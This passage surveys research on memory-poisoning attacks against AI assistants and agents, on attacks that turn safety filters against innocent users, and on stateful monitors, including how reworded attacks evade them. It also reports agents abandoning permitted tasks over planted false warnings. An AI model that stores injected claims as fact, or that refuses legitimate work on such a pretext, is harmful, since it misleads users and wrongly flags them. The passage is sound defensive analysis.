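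The imitations relied partly on leaked instructions, so the researchers also tried the attack on the companies' real websites. It planted the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude, 22 of 25 on Kimi and 16 of 25 on Gemini. The researchers used only attacks that had already worked on that model in the laboratory, so the results show that laboratory successes usually carry over to the real product, not that Claude stores 96% of such memories. For behaviour goals, 18 of 19 live attempts on Claude worked. Combining that result with the laboratory rate of 64.2% suggests an overall success rate of roughly 61%, if attacks that failed in the laboratory would also have failed on the website.

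### From storage to use

For GPT-5.5 and behaviour goals, the injection rate was 99.8%. When the later conversation was on a related topic, the retrieval rate was 92% and the usage rate 54%. Multiplying them gives the chance that a poisoned document eventually affects an answer:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

The paper's own end-to-end rates for GPT-5.5 are a little higher: 58% when a separate model chooses which memories to retrieve, an estimated 60.5% when the system searches for memories with a similar meaning, and 54% when the model sees every stored memory. Pulipaka and colleagues treat the last setup as the one ChatGPT uses.

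The multiplication probably gives too low a figure because it treats retrieval and use as unrelated. GPT-5.5 used 54% of the false memories when it saw all of them, but 61% of those that the separate model retrieved, presumably because that model tended to pick the most relevant ones. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since each figure is based on only 100 conversations. In any case, about half of the attacks on GPT-5.5 eventually influenced a related conversation. Among the five models in the end-to-end analysis, the rate with the separate model ranged from 41% for GPT-5.4 to 74% for Gemini.

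The effect nearly disappears when the later conversation is about an unrelated topic. Across the six models, the system retrieved only 3% to 8% of false behaviour memories for unrelated questions, and even when the memories were in the models' context, the models used at most 6% of them. GPT-5.5 used none in 100 conversations. Agents used them somewhat more often, at rates of 6% to 17% on unrelated tasks.

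A false safety note would probably show the same pattern, since ChatGPT uses safety summaries only when they are relevant. A planted note about violence would have no effect while the user plans a holiday, but it would matter if she asked how much of her father's sedative is dangerous. A guarded answer to that question could do real harm.

### False claims about the person

Of the planted memories, those the paper calls fabricated personal attributes are closest to a false safety note. They include invented debts, illnesses, mental health conditions and criminal convictions, such as a 2021 conviction of the user for identity theft.

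Personal attributes were the hardest kind of behaviour goal to plant on all six models when the model managed its own memory. The table gives the rates from the paper's appendix. The first three columns of rates are low because they average over three versions of the attack and five defence settings. The last three average over the main attack and the weak older one, with no defences, so they aren't comparable with the first three.

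| Model | Personal, model saves | Commercial, model saves | Political, model saves | Personal, separate manager | Commercial, separate manager | Political, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 42.7% | 37.4% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 28.8% | 28.5% | 39.2% | 42.4% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 12.4% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.8% | 17.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 26.0% |
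| Kimi K2.6 | 32.5% | 36.4% | 37.4% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 41.4% | 48.3% | 45.4% |

This is only mildly reassuring, because the gaps are small and the pattern doesn't hold with a separate manager, where personal attributes became the easiest kind to plant on Claude. The extra difficulty also can't have helped GPT-5.5 much against the main attack. With no defences, it stored 499 of the 500 false behaviour memories, so it must have stored at least 92 of the 93 personal attributes. With a separate manager, the published counts imply that the main attack planted between 65% and 78% of the personal attributes.

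Part of the difficulty may come from privacy rules. ChatGPT's leaked instructions prohibit saving sensitive data. Kimi and DeepSeek showed the same gap without such a rule, so privacy rules can't be the whole explanation. But a safety record exists to hold sensitive information about people, so its writer could hardly follow a rule against saving it.

Once stored, false personal attributes were among the most influential memories. In tests where half of the conversations were on unrelated topics, the models used 40% of them on average, second only to product promotions at 41.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in 20 of 39 conversations. At least 18 of those 20 conversations must have been on related topics, because Claude used only two false memories of any kind in unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues observed that models often treated an invented illness or money problem as a real constraint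 and changed their advice to fit it.

The numbers are small, and the published rates group false memories of criminal convictions with those of divorces and hobbies. Still, a model that adjusts a budget for a debt the user doesn't have might well treat a user more cautiously if its memory contained a false history of violence.

### A writer that never sees the document

OpenAI uses a separate model to write safety summaries, so the tests with a separate memory manager are the better comparison. In those tests, the manager received only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the poisoned document. It still saved 75% of the false behaviour memories when the assistant was GPT-5.5.

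The hidden passage led the assistant to repeat the attacker's false claim in its answer as if it were information about the user, and the manager then recorded it. This is laundering in the sense used earlier, because nothing connected the claim to the document when the manager read it. Keeping suspicious documents away from the writer therefore isn't enough if the writer trusts the assistant's own words.

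The researchers tested five small models as the manager on the same 420 conversations, and the share of false memories saved ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The cautious managers often saved nothing in doubtful cases, and a model that wrote safety records this way would also miss some real warnings.

### False facts, repetition and summaries

Many of these attacks work because an assistant obeys a request to save something. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, looked at other ways for false content to get in. They distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

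- an explicit instruction to save something
- a standing instruction to keep whatever seems relevant
- a summary that the agent makes when a session ends or its working space fills up
- a reusable procedure that the agent writes after finishing a task

Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases and six classes of attack. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. After each task they checked whether the false content was in memory, then gave the agent a related request in a new session. In the table, "used later" is the share of stored memories that affected the agent's response to that request.

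| Class of attack | OpenClaw, stored | OpenClaw, used later | Hermes, stored | Hermes, used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit command to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that a summary treats the claim as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact with no command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
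| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step hidden in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Averaged over the classes, about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of attacks on Hermes got into memory and later had an effect. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from their design. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that make an agent's memory useful also make it easier to poison.

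The rows on false facts and repetition are the most relevant to safety records. A safety writer has no obvious reason to obey a request to save something, so an attack that relied on a command might fail completely. A false fact needs no command, and repetition affects the summarising itself. Someone trying to make a user look dangerous could easily return to the same threat several times. But the tests used only one model, and many gave the agent the false content directly instead of having it fetch an email or a web page. The contrast between the two agents is more reliable than any single percentage.

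### Attackers who know the victim

People who want to get somebody else flagged will often know that person. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), a study of agents that manage email and calendars, includes attackers who are strangers to the victim and others who are colleagues, contractors or business partners. Those in the second group know the victim's projects, so they can write more convincing messages. None of the attackers can get into the victim's account.

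The GhostWriter attack arrives as an ordinary-looking message. In one example, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the false content entered memory about 98% of the time, and the agents retrieved and followed it about 60% of the time on average.

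The 98% is not very surprising. Torres and colleagues point out that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction, so an agent that stores all of its user's mail will store the dishonest mail too. A safety writer that records only signs of serious danger would discard most of that mail. The activation rate is more worrying, because the agents often acted on a stored claim without checking its source.

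Earlier attacks assumed more access. In 2025, Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced MINJA in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker talks directly to the agent and leads it to save a harmful plan. A January 2026 study of agents that handle health records questioned MINJA's idealised conditions. Torres and colleagues call this kind of attack impractical because the attacker would need the victim's login details to talk to their personal agent.

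That objection is much weaker for safety records. MINJA's assumption is unrealistic for a stranger, but it fits two of the groups most likely to tamper with these records. A flatmate or former partner may know the password or find the laptop open, and a user who wants to put false reassurance into their own record already has full access.

*Hidden in Memory* contains some evidence about this kind of access. To prepare a later test, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save false statements about the user. GPT-5.5 saved 98% of the behaviour statements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 93%. Claude's rate was much lower for poisoned documents, at 64.2%, which suggests that it was partly protecting the user against strangers. It has little basis for treating someone typing in the user's own account as a stranger.

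### What happens to a false memory over time

Most of these tests check a false memory once, in a later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows false memories through longer runs of work. The researchers built 155 task sequences in banking, travel, workplace software and the messaging service Slack, and tested five memory systems. One poisoned piece of text appears in the results of a tool the agent uses, normally during its first task. The agent then continues with ordinary work while the researchers track what happens to the memory.

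The table shows how often the attacker achieved their aim in at least one later task. The plain and tuned attacks ran on sequences within one area of work, and the tuned version was adapted to each memory system. The last column comes from mixed sequences in which the agent's memory already held about 48 harmless conversations. The model was GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Memory system | Plain attack, stored | Plain attack, succeeded later | Tuned attack, succeeded later | Attack after a long harmless history, succeeded later |
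|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

Storing a false memory was clearly easier than making the attack succeed. Four of the five systems kept nearly everything, but the plain attack later succeeded in fewer than half of the runs on each of them. Sometimes the false content was stored but never retrieved. In one banking run, Graphiti held an exact copy of the attacker's text, but its search returned a list of facts that omitted it.

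A long harmless history gave some protection, because the agent's attention was divided between the false memory and hundreds of harmless messages. Even where attacks succeeded in many runs, they affected about 5% of individual tasks at most. Safety summaries may offer much less of this protection. If a model writes them only when it sees signs of danger, an innocent user will have few or none, so a single false summary could be the whole record.

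After an agent retrieved a false memory and acted on it, it sometimes wrote a new note about what it had done that repeated the attacker's content. With the tuned attack, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that returned false content included at least one of these later copies, depending on the memory system. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies can make a malicious instruction look like an established practice.

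A safety record could spread into new summaries if the model that writes them has already read the old ones. A reviewer might then count the copies as separate warnings, as with repeated flags that share a cause. Deleting the original would also leave the copies behind.

### Differences between personal memory and safety records

A safety record has its own writer and a narrower scope than personal memory. Most of the memories planted in these studies, such as a preference for a particular brand of mixer, would not belong in OpenAI's safety summaries. But the narrower scope gives little protection against someone who wants to make a user look violent, because the writer looks for signs of violence.

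Another difference is that the researchers could inspect the assistant's memory after every attempt. Someone trying to plant a safety note cannot, which makes it harder to improve an attack by trial and error. But the attack that Pulipaka and colleagues developed on other models still worked on GPT-5.5, so an attacker may not need feedback from the target if they can practise on a similar system. For safety summaries, though, an outsider would have to guess what a similar system looks like.

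All four studies count an attack as successful when false content enters the assistant's memory and has an effect. A dangerous user would instead want to keep a true warning out of the record or make it sound harmless. The ease of adding a false memory is therefore poor evidence of how easily someone could suppress a true one.

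## Experiments that turn safety filters against innocent users

A false memory affects a user only when a later conversation makes it relevant, but an attack on a safety filter can affect them immediately. In a *jailbreak*, someone words a harmful request so that the filter lets it through. The reverse attack makes the filter reject another person's harmless request. For example, a nurse might ask an assistant to tidy a ward's rota and get a refusal because an attacker has hidden a few odd characters in the software she uses. She sees only the refusal, so she can't tell what set off the filter.

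### Hidden text and corrupted training

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, described this problem early, in a paper they first released in October 2024. They consider four kinds of attacker:

- one who has a copy of the filter and can add text to the victim's *prompt template*, the standing text that a program wraps around whatever the user types
- one who can add text to the template but can study the filter only by sending it requests
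- one who slips bad examples into a model's *fine-tuning*, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task
- one who corrupts the fine-tuning and also adds a trigger phrase to the template, so that the model refuses when the phrase is present

The researchers tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of filter models. They also tested models that refuse unsafe requests on their own, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. An attacker with a copy of Llama Guard 3 could block more than 97% of harmless requests with about 30 characters of hidden text. The attack worked just as well when the researchers banned a list of toxic words from the hidden text, though it then needed about 50 characters.

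The attack worked better on newer versions of the filter. When the hidden text appeared at a random place in the request, the first Llama Guard blocked 53.5% of requests and the third blocked 83.5%. Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but they also reduced the share of unsafe requests the filter caught to below 30%.

After fine-tuning on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests, but only when the prompt contained the trigger phrase. Fine-tuning it on 10 poisoned examples without a trigger produced a refusal rate of 57%. The same two attacks on GPT-4o produced refusal rates of only 12.5% and 2.3%, respectively. Hidden text also had a fairly small effect on GPT-4o, which refused 12% to 16% of harmless requests when the attacker had no copy of the model.

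### Altered pictures

Filters that check pictures have a similar weakness. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes, which still looked harmless to people. They imagined an attacker posting such pictures online for others to download and use. Four filters wrongly flagged 76% to 86% of the altered pictures, even when they came with ordinary requests that the attacker had not seen in advance.

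The attacker could also choose which violation the filter reported. Llama Guard 3 Vision gave about 80% of the altered pictures the label the attacker had chosen, either violent crime or sex-related crime. The label matters more for safety records than the refusal does, because a stored violent-crime label could outlast the harmless photograph that caused it.

The main limitation is that the attacker needs a copy of the filter. Pictures altered to fool one filter fooled another less than 4% of the time, so a company that keeps its filter private has good protection. Ordinary image compression gives much less protection, lowering the success rate from 78% to 71% in one test.

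### Documents that make an assistant refuse

Many assistants answer questions with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to the model along with the question. Outsiders can often add to the collection, for instance by posting a review or editing a wiki.

*Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that one planted "blocker" document can stop a system that retrieves documents from answering a chosen question. The attacker tries the question on the system repeatedly and edits the document until the system stops answering. Across six small and medium-sized models, this blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered. The blockers had no effect on other questions because the system never retrieved them for those.

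An attacker would usually want to hide something, such as a restaurant's bad reviews, so the person asking is a bystander. Many of the refusals also had nothing to do with danger. Some documents led the model to reply that it lacked information, which gives a company no reason to suspect the user.

Models that are quicker to refuse may be easier to block. Of the three models that Shafran and colleagues could compare directly, Llama 2 scored highest on a standard trustworthiness test and was also the most vulnerable. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the link is plausible because the attack exploits a model's caution.

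Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used a cruder method that needs no access to the model. They planted documents containing a plainly dangerous request, and the model refused that request instead of answering the user's question. GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of questions from one collection and about 25% from two others. The dangerous request reaches the model in the same input as the user's question, so a filter that scanned the whole input might attribute it to the user. Suo and colleagues measured only refusals and did not test this.

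*SafeRAG* (2025), a benchmark for retrieval systems, includes denial of access as one of its four attack tasks. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the benchmark has only 100 test pairs, all in Chinese.

### Whether the weakness persists

The older document attacks are much less effective on newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested them in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, using a large collection of ordinary search questions. The method from Suo and colleagues blocked only 5.6% of questions on GPT-5.2, and none after a filter removed documents that looked like prompt injection. The method from Shafran and colleagues blocked 21.5%, or 5% with the filter.

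Li and colleagues then built an attack that uses documents to make the answer to an ordinary question look risky, for instance by saying that a court's protective order covers it. The documents contain no instructions to the model, which refuses under its own rules. The attacker prepares each document on a stand-in system without needing to query the real one. Across nine models, the attack's success rate after filtering was 67% higher, in relative terms, than the average for the best earlier attack in each test.

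False warnings can also make agents fail legitimate tasks. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) added an invented compliance notice to material that an agent would read during such a task. The notice was correctly labelled as coming from an unverified source. The table shows how often, across 51 tasks, the agent completed the normal version but failed the version with the false notice.

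| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The rise in the last column is largely due to agents following the cautious instructions, which told them to stop at any sign of a warning or restriction. But a worried company might well write instructions like these. If it had tested Gemini only on normal tasks, it would have noticed nothing wrong, because Gemini completed 96% of them under both sets of instructions.

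In a smaller test with 15 tasks, Xiao labelled the source of each item and told agents to check warnings against official records. With the false notice present, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. Xiao supplied the labels, but a real product would itself have to determine which sources to trust.

False warnings can also hurt people who never use the assistant. Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary Servitude*, planted reviews on pages about travel businesses such as diving centres and taxi drivers. The reviews accused the legitimate businesses of hiding a safety hazard and recommended an invented competitor. Agents then chose the competitor for 60.4% of queries. When the reviews alleged unethical conduct instead, agents chose it for 8.2%, about the same as when the reviews only praised the competitor.

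This suggests that claims of danger influence these models unusually strongly, which is a risk for anyone falsely described as dangerous. But an agent that avoids a doubtful diving centre does its user very little harm, so it has some reason to act on weak evidence. A company should require stronger evidence before restricting someone's account. Zendel and colleagues found that an instruction to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%, at least against an attacker who did not adapt to it.

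Attackers can also deny access without making a false accusation. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that made agents' safety checks run so long that the agents stalled.

### How much access the attacker needs

A common objection to these experiments is that the attacker must already control something important. This objection is strong for the attacks on prompt templates and training data, but weaker for planted documents and warnings.

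| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a template (Zhang and colleagues) | Change the victim's software, or trick the victim into using a bad template | Requests fail repeatedly |
| Corrupted fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | Add examples to the model's training data | Requests fail repeatedly, for anyone who uses the model |
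| Altered pictures (Shi and colleagues) | Have a copy of the filter and get a picture to the user | Requests that include the picture usually fail |
| Blocker documents (Shafran and colleagues) | Add a document, edit it and query the system many times | One question goes unanswered |
| Documents that suggest a risk (Li and colleagues) | Add one document per question | One question goes unanswered |
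| False warnings to agents (Xiao) | Write text that the agent will read | One task stops |

Someone who can change the files on a victim's computer could do far worse than cause refusals. A flatmate with access to the laptop who wants to get the victim flagged could just type a threat, which would be simpler and more convincing than a carefully optimised string of characters. Zhang and colleagues reply that hidden text is harder to notice than a program that has stopped working. That is true, but mainly matters to an attacker who wants the disruption to last.

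The attacks that need less access also tend to do less harm to any one person. A planted document takes effect only when somebody asks the right question, and the attacker may not know who that will be. To target a particular person, the attacker would have to send them a file or message and hope that they show it to an assistant.

### From a refusal to a lasting mark

A single refused request is usually a nuisance, but repeated refusals can shut someone out of a service they depend on. A lasting mark against the account is worse still, since it could change how the company treats the user after the attack ends. The experiments demonstrate single and repeated refusals, but none tested whether a mark remains on the account afterward. Shi and colleagues come closest. They say a service "may escalate enforcement" after false alarms, but they did not measure whether any service does.

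For a lasting mark to follow, several things would have to be true of the product:

- The attack produces a flag or score. An assistant can decline to answer without the company recording any violation.
- The company keeps that flag or score after the request has failed.
- The company attributes it to the user, even though the text or picture that caused it came from somebody else.
- The flag has consequences, either because it is serious enough alone or because the company counts repeated flags.
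- Nobody notices the mistake and removes the flag first.

Anthropic's long-lived safety scores and OpenAI's planned account pauses fit parts of this list. It is unclear whether either company would count a flag caused by a document or a tampered template. Companies sometimes suspend innocent users by mistake, but a wrongly flagged account is not in itself evidence of an attack.

Even a weak attack would be a concern if a company counted each user's flags. GPT-4o refused 12% to 16% of harmless requests when they contained hidden text, so a user who sent 50 requests through a tampered template could expect six to eight refusals. If the company recorded each refusal as a violation and restricted accounts after three, the attack would almost certainly get the user's account restricted, even though most of the requests would not be refused.

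Human review should stop many of these cases. A reviewer who opens an altered photograph will see an ordinary street, and one who reads the nurse's request will find a rota followed by gibberish. Human review offers no protection if the company deletes the original before anyone looks at it, or if the sanction is mild enough to be applied automatically.

Users may not be able to clear up a false alarm by explaining themselves either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from people defending computer systems, found that models refused more often when users said they were authorised, even though no attacker was involved. The results suggest that models treat such explanations as a sign of a jailbreak. If so, an innocent user who protests could add to the evidence against them.

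Filters also make many mistakes when no one is attacking, which would make an attack harder to spot. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding one prompt-injection detector cut an agent's success rate on harmless web tasks from 99% to 8%. A company with a filter like that could not tell from the number of refusals whether anyone was attacking its users. It could learn more by sending altered pictures and planted documents through its own test accounts, then checking whether those accounts were treated more strictly afterwards.

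## Experiments with monitors that link sessions and accounts

A filter that judges each request separately can also miss harm, because people can spread a harmful task over many requests. Office workers ask assistants for staff lists, email templates and login pages every day, but someone who collects all three may be preparing a scam. Developers have therefore started to build *stateful monitors*, which detect misuse by combining evidence from several messages, sessions or accounts. Anything such a monitor stores about a user's earlier sessions is a safety record.

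Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much spreading a harmful task across conversations helps attackers. They gave nine models two harmful tasks and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. On average, attackers succeeded in 18.7% of runs when the whole task came in one request, 26% when it came in steps within one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Two of the models resisted about equally well in every format.

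*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a real campaign against thirty targets in which attackers split their work with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Attacks spread over a long history

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) introduced a test called CSTM-Bench, which has two splits of 54 scenarios each. Each scenario is an invented history of roughly 20 sessions with an agent that has a fixed job, such as customer support. In each split, 26 scenarios contain an attack, each of a different type, and 14 contain only routine work. The other 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, for instance because a long run of ordinary approvals ends with one more request for approval.

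The two splits differ only in the attacks. For the reworded split, a model rewrote the suspicious sessions so that fewer of them looked suspicious on their own. In 12 of the 26 attacks, a judge that read one session at a time no longer found anything wrong.

Azarafrooz compared three designs, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simplest judges each session alone and flags the whole history if any session looks bad. The second gives the model the full log at once. The third uses a small ranked memory. A separate program scores how unusual each message is for the agent's job, and the model reads at most the 50 most unusual.

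| Design | Attacks caught, original split | Attacks caught, reworded split | False alarms, routine work | False alarms, hard harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Ranked memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first two designs caught only about half of the attacks in the reworded split. The model that read the full log had all the evidence, and even the longest log took up only about 15% of what it could read at once, so lack of space does not explain its misses. The attacks it missed included six that the session-by-session judge caught.

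Why the ranked memory did better is less clear. No attack history had more than 40 messages, so a memory with room for 50 never filled up. The benefit must have come from leaving out ordinary messages, ranking the rest by suspicion, or the model's instructions, which were different for this design. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

The false alarms on routine work show how small errors add up over a long history. The harmless histories averaged about 17 sessions. If a judge wrongly flags 1.4% of sessions, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 21% of such histories, which matches the rate in the table. A company that marks an account after any single flag will wrongly mark many users with long histories.

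These numbers are too small to rank the designs reliably. Azarafrooz warns that the margins of error overlap and that the results should be read as directional. The data are synthetic, and the instructions were first drafts. Claude models did both the judging and the rewording, so the rewording might not work as well against another company's model.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

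CSTM-Bench looks at one history at a time, but an attacker can also divide a task among several accounts. Brown and colleagues built a monitor for this in May 2026. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. An ordinary filter gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A model turns the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
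3. The monitor adds the request to the group with the most similar embedding, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Each group keeps its most suspicious members, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the request or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the evidence together and either allows or refuses the request.

In step 3, the monitor picks the group *j* with the largest value of e · cⱼ, where e is the new request's embedding and cⱼ is the centre of group *j*. A group is suspicious enough for step 4 when the sum of its highest scores passes a threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

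Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary filter caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary filter 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. They report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, but these figures don't show that directly because the two comparisons use different false-positive rates.

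The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because a company can't undo a data theft by detecting it afterwards. The language model read only the few requests that reached step 4, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

In one example from the paper, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 harmless conversations, which is more than the number of harmful ones. A setting that caught 85% of attacks had a false-positive rate of 4.3%, which would affect nearly 1,200 harmless conversations. The ordinary filter would have needed to disrupt about 2,450 harmless conversations to catch as many attacks. The stateful monitor is clearly better, but its refusals would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

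### Counting what a user has obtained

Magnet, which Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, ignores what users say they want and records what they have obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. For phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, the list might include a password form, an email template and instructions for hosting a web page. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components it contains. Magnet then combines the sessions:

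V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Each v is a row of ones and zeros for one session, with a 1 for every component the user obtained. V has a 1 for every component obtained in any session. Magnet flags the user when V covers a large enough share of the components for any attack.

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. They report only percentages, which are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 other cases. The counts below assume that split.

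| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 of 168 (44.6%) | 3 of 168 |
| Ranked memory of 20 messages | 121 of 168 (72.0%) | 7 of 168 |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 (75.0%) | 6 of 168 |

Looking across sessions helped a great deal, but Magnet caught only five more attacks than the ranked memory. Magnet may be harder to overwhelm, though. When the researchers filled histories with 25 copies of one session, Magnet's catch rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the ranked memory's fell from 59% to 43%. But the ranked memory caught 71% with 15 copies, so these rates fluctuate a lot.

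The tests covered only phishing and incendiary weapons, and assumed an attacker who uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector. Magnet also can't detect an attack that no expert has listed.

Magnet ignores stated intentions, which protects it against false reassurance but prevents a true explanation from helping an honest researcher. A 1 in a user's record never returns to 0, so anything a flatmate obtains on a borrowed laptop stays in the owner's record permanently.

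### Scoring the direction of a conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, apply a similar idea within a single conversation. Their Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, from July, tracks how far the conversation has drifted from its starting point, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often. The simplest version adds these together, after putting them on a common scale:

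risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × decline in refusals

This sum worked badly. The researchers measured it by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the sum reached only 0.598 on a benchmark of synthetic conversations. A small neural network using the same signals and a few others reached 0.993, but fell to 0.829 when the researchers paraphrased the benchmark. Another version, trained to ignore the type of attack, stayed at 0.919, but it averaged only about 0.65 on types of attack missing from its training.

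A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a sensible threshold. With a threshold of 0.476, chosen to catch 90% of attacks in the synthetic data, a version of the second network flagged every ordinary chat in a sample of real conversations. Raising the threshold to 0.492 eliminated these false alarms, and the network still caught every attack in the benchmark. The researchers used the same ordinary chats to choose the new threshold and to measure its false alarms, so the perfect result is probably too optimistic. The two thresholds differ by only 0.016, so a slight change in how people write could bring the false alarms back.

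### How laundering works

CSTM-Bench builds its attacks from four operations, one of which is laundering. In Azarafrooz's example, a confidential value enters a system marked as a secret. In a later session, an agent summarises it in neutral prose for a weekly digest. In another session, the digest is attached to a status update that is sent outside the company. The summary keeps the value but omits its origin and sensitivity, so nothing in the final message shows that it came from a protected source.

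The same thing can happen to a safety record. Suppose a teacher finds a violent story in a pupil's homework and asks an assistant how to respond. The first note might be "asked for advice about a pupil's violent story". A summary of several notes shortens this to "discussed a violent story set in a school", and the next summary shortens that to "violent content about a school". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but the last makes the teacher sound dangerous. Laundering can also hide real danger, as when "wants to hurt his brother" becomes "conflict with his brother" and then "stress at home".

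A more careful summariser at the end of the chain can't repair this. Azarafrooz uses a result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, to argue that monitors should read requests rather than the logs produced later. It applies equally well to notes. If X is what really happened, N₁ is the first note and N₂ is a summary written only from N₁, then

I(X; N₁) ≥ I(X; N₂)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. The inequality means that the second note never contains more information about what happened than the first. It no longer applies if the second writer can also read the original conversation, which is another reason to keep conversations for as long as the notes about them.

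CSTM-Bench provides some evidence on how well monitors detect laundering in an agent's work. Of its 26 attack types, 11 involve laundering. Both the full-log design and the ranked memory caught all 11 in the original split. In the reworded split, the full-log design caught 5 and the ranked memory caught 8. Each did about as well on the other 15 types in that split, so laundering doesn't seem to have made attacks unusually hard to catch.

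None of these studies measured how much information a safety record loses when a model summarises it repeatedly. The closest evidence comes from the memory experiments described earlier, where an assistant repeated a stranger's claim and, in only one step, a separate memory manager saved it as a fact about the user. OpenAI's safety summaries could lose information through repeated summarising if the model writes them from older summaries rather than from the conversations, but OpenAI has not explained which it uses.

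### Suspicion by resemblance

Innocent people can look suspicious because their work resembles an attack. A web designer may build a login page, write a password-reset email and put a site online in the same month. Magnet's list could show the same three 1s for this designer as for a scammer, and it would not record the purpose or the client.

The experiments measured some of these errors. Even the best design misjudged the hard harmless cases in 3 of 14 CSTM-Bench scenarios. In Mishra and colleagues' benchmark, the simple sum usually ranked harmless chats about people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing as riskier than attempts to build a profile of a private person, because the harmless chats contained more names.

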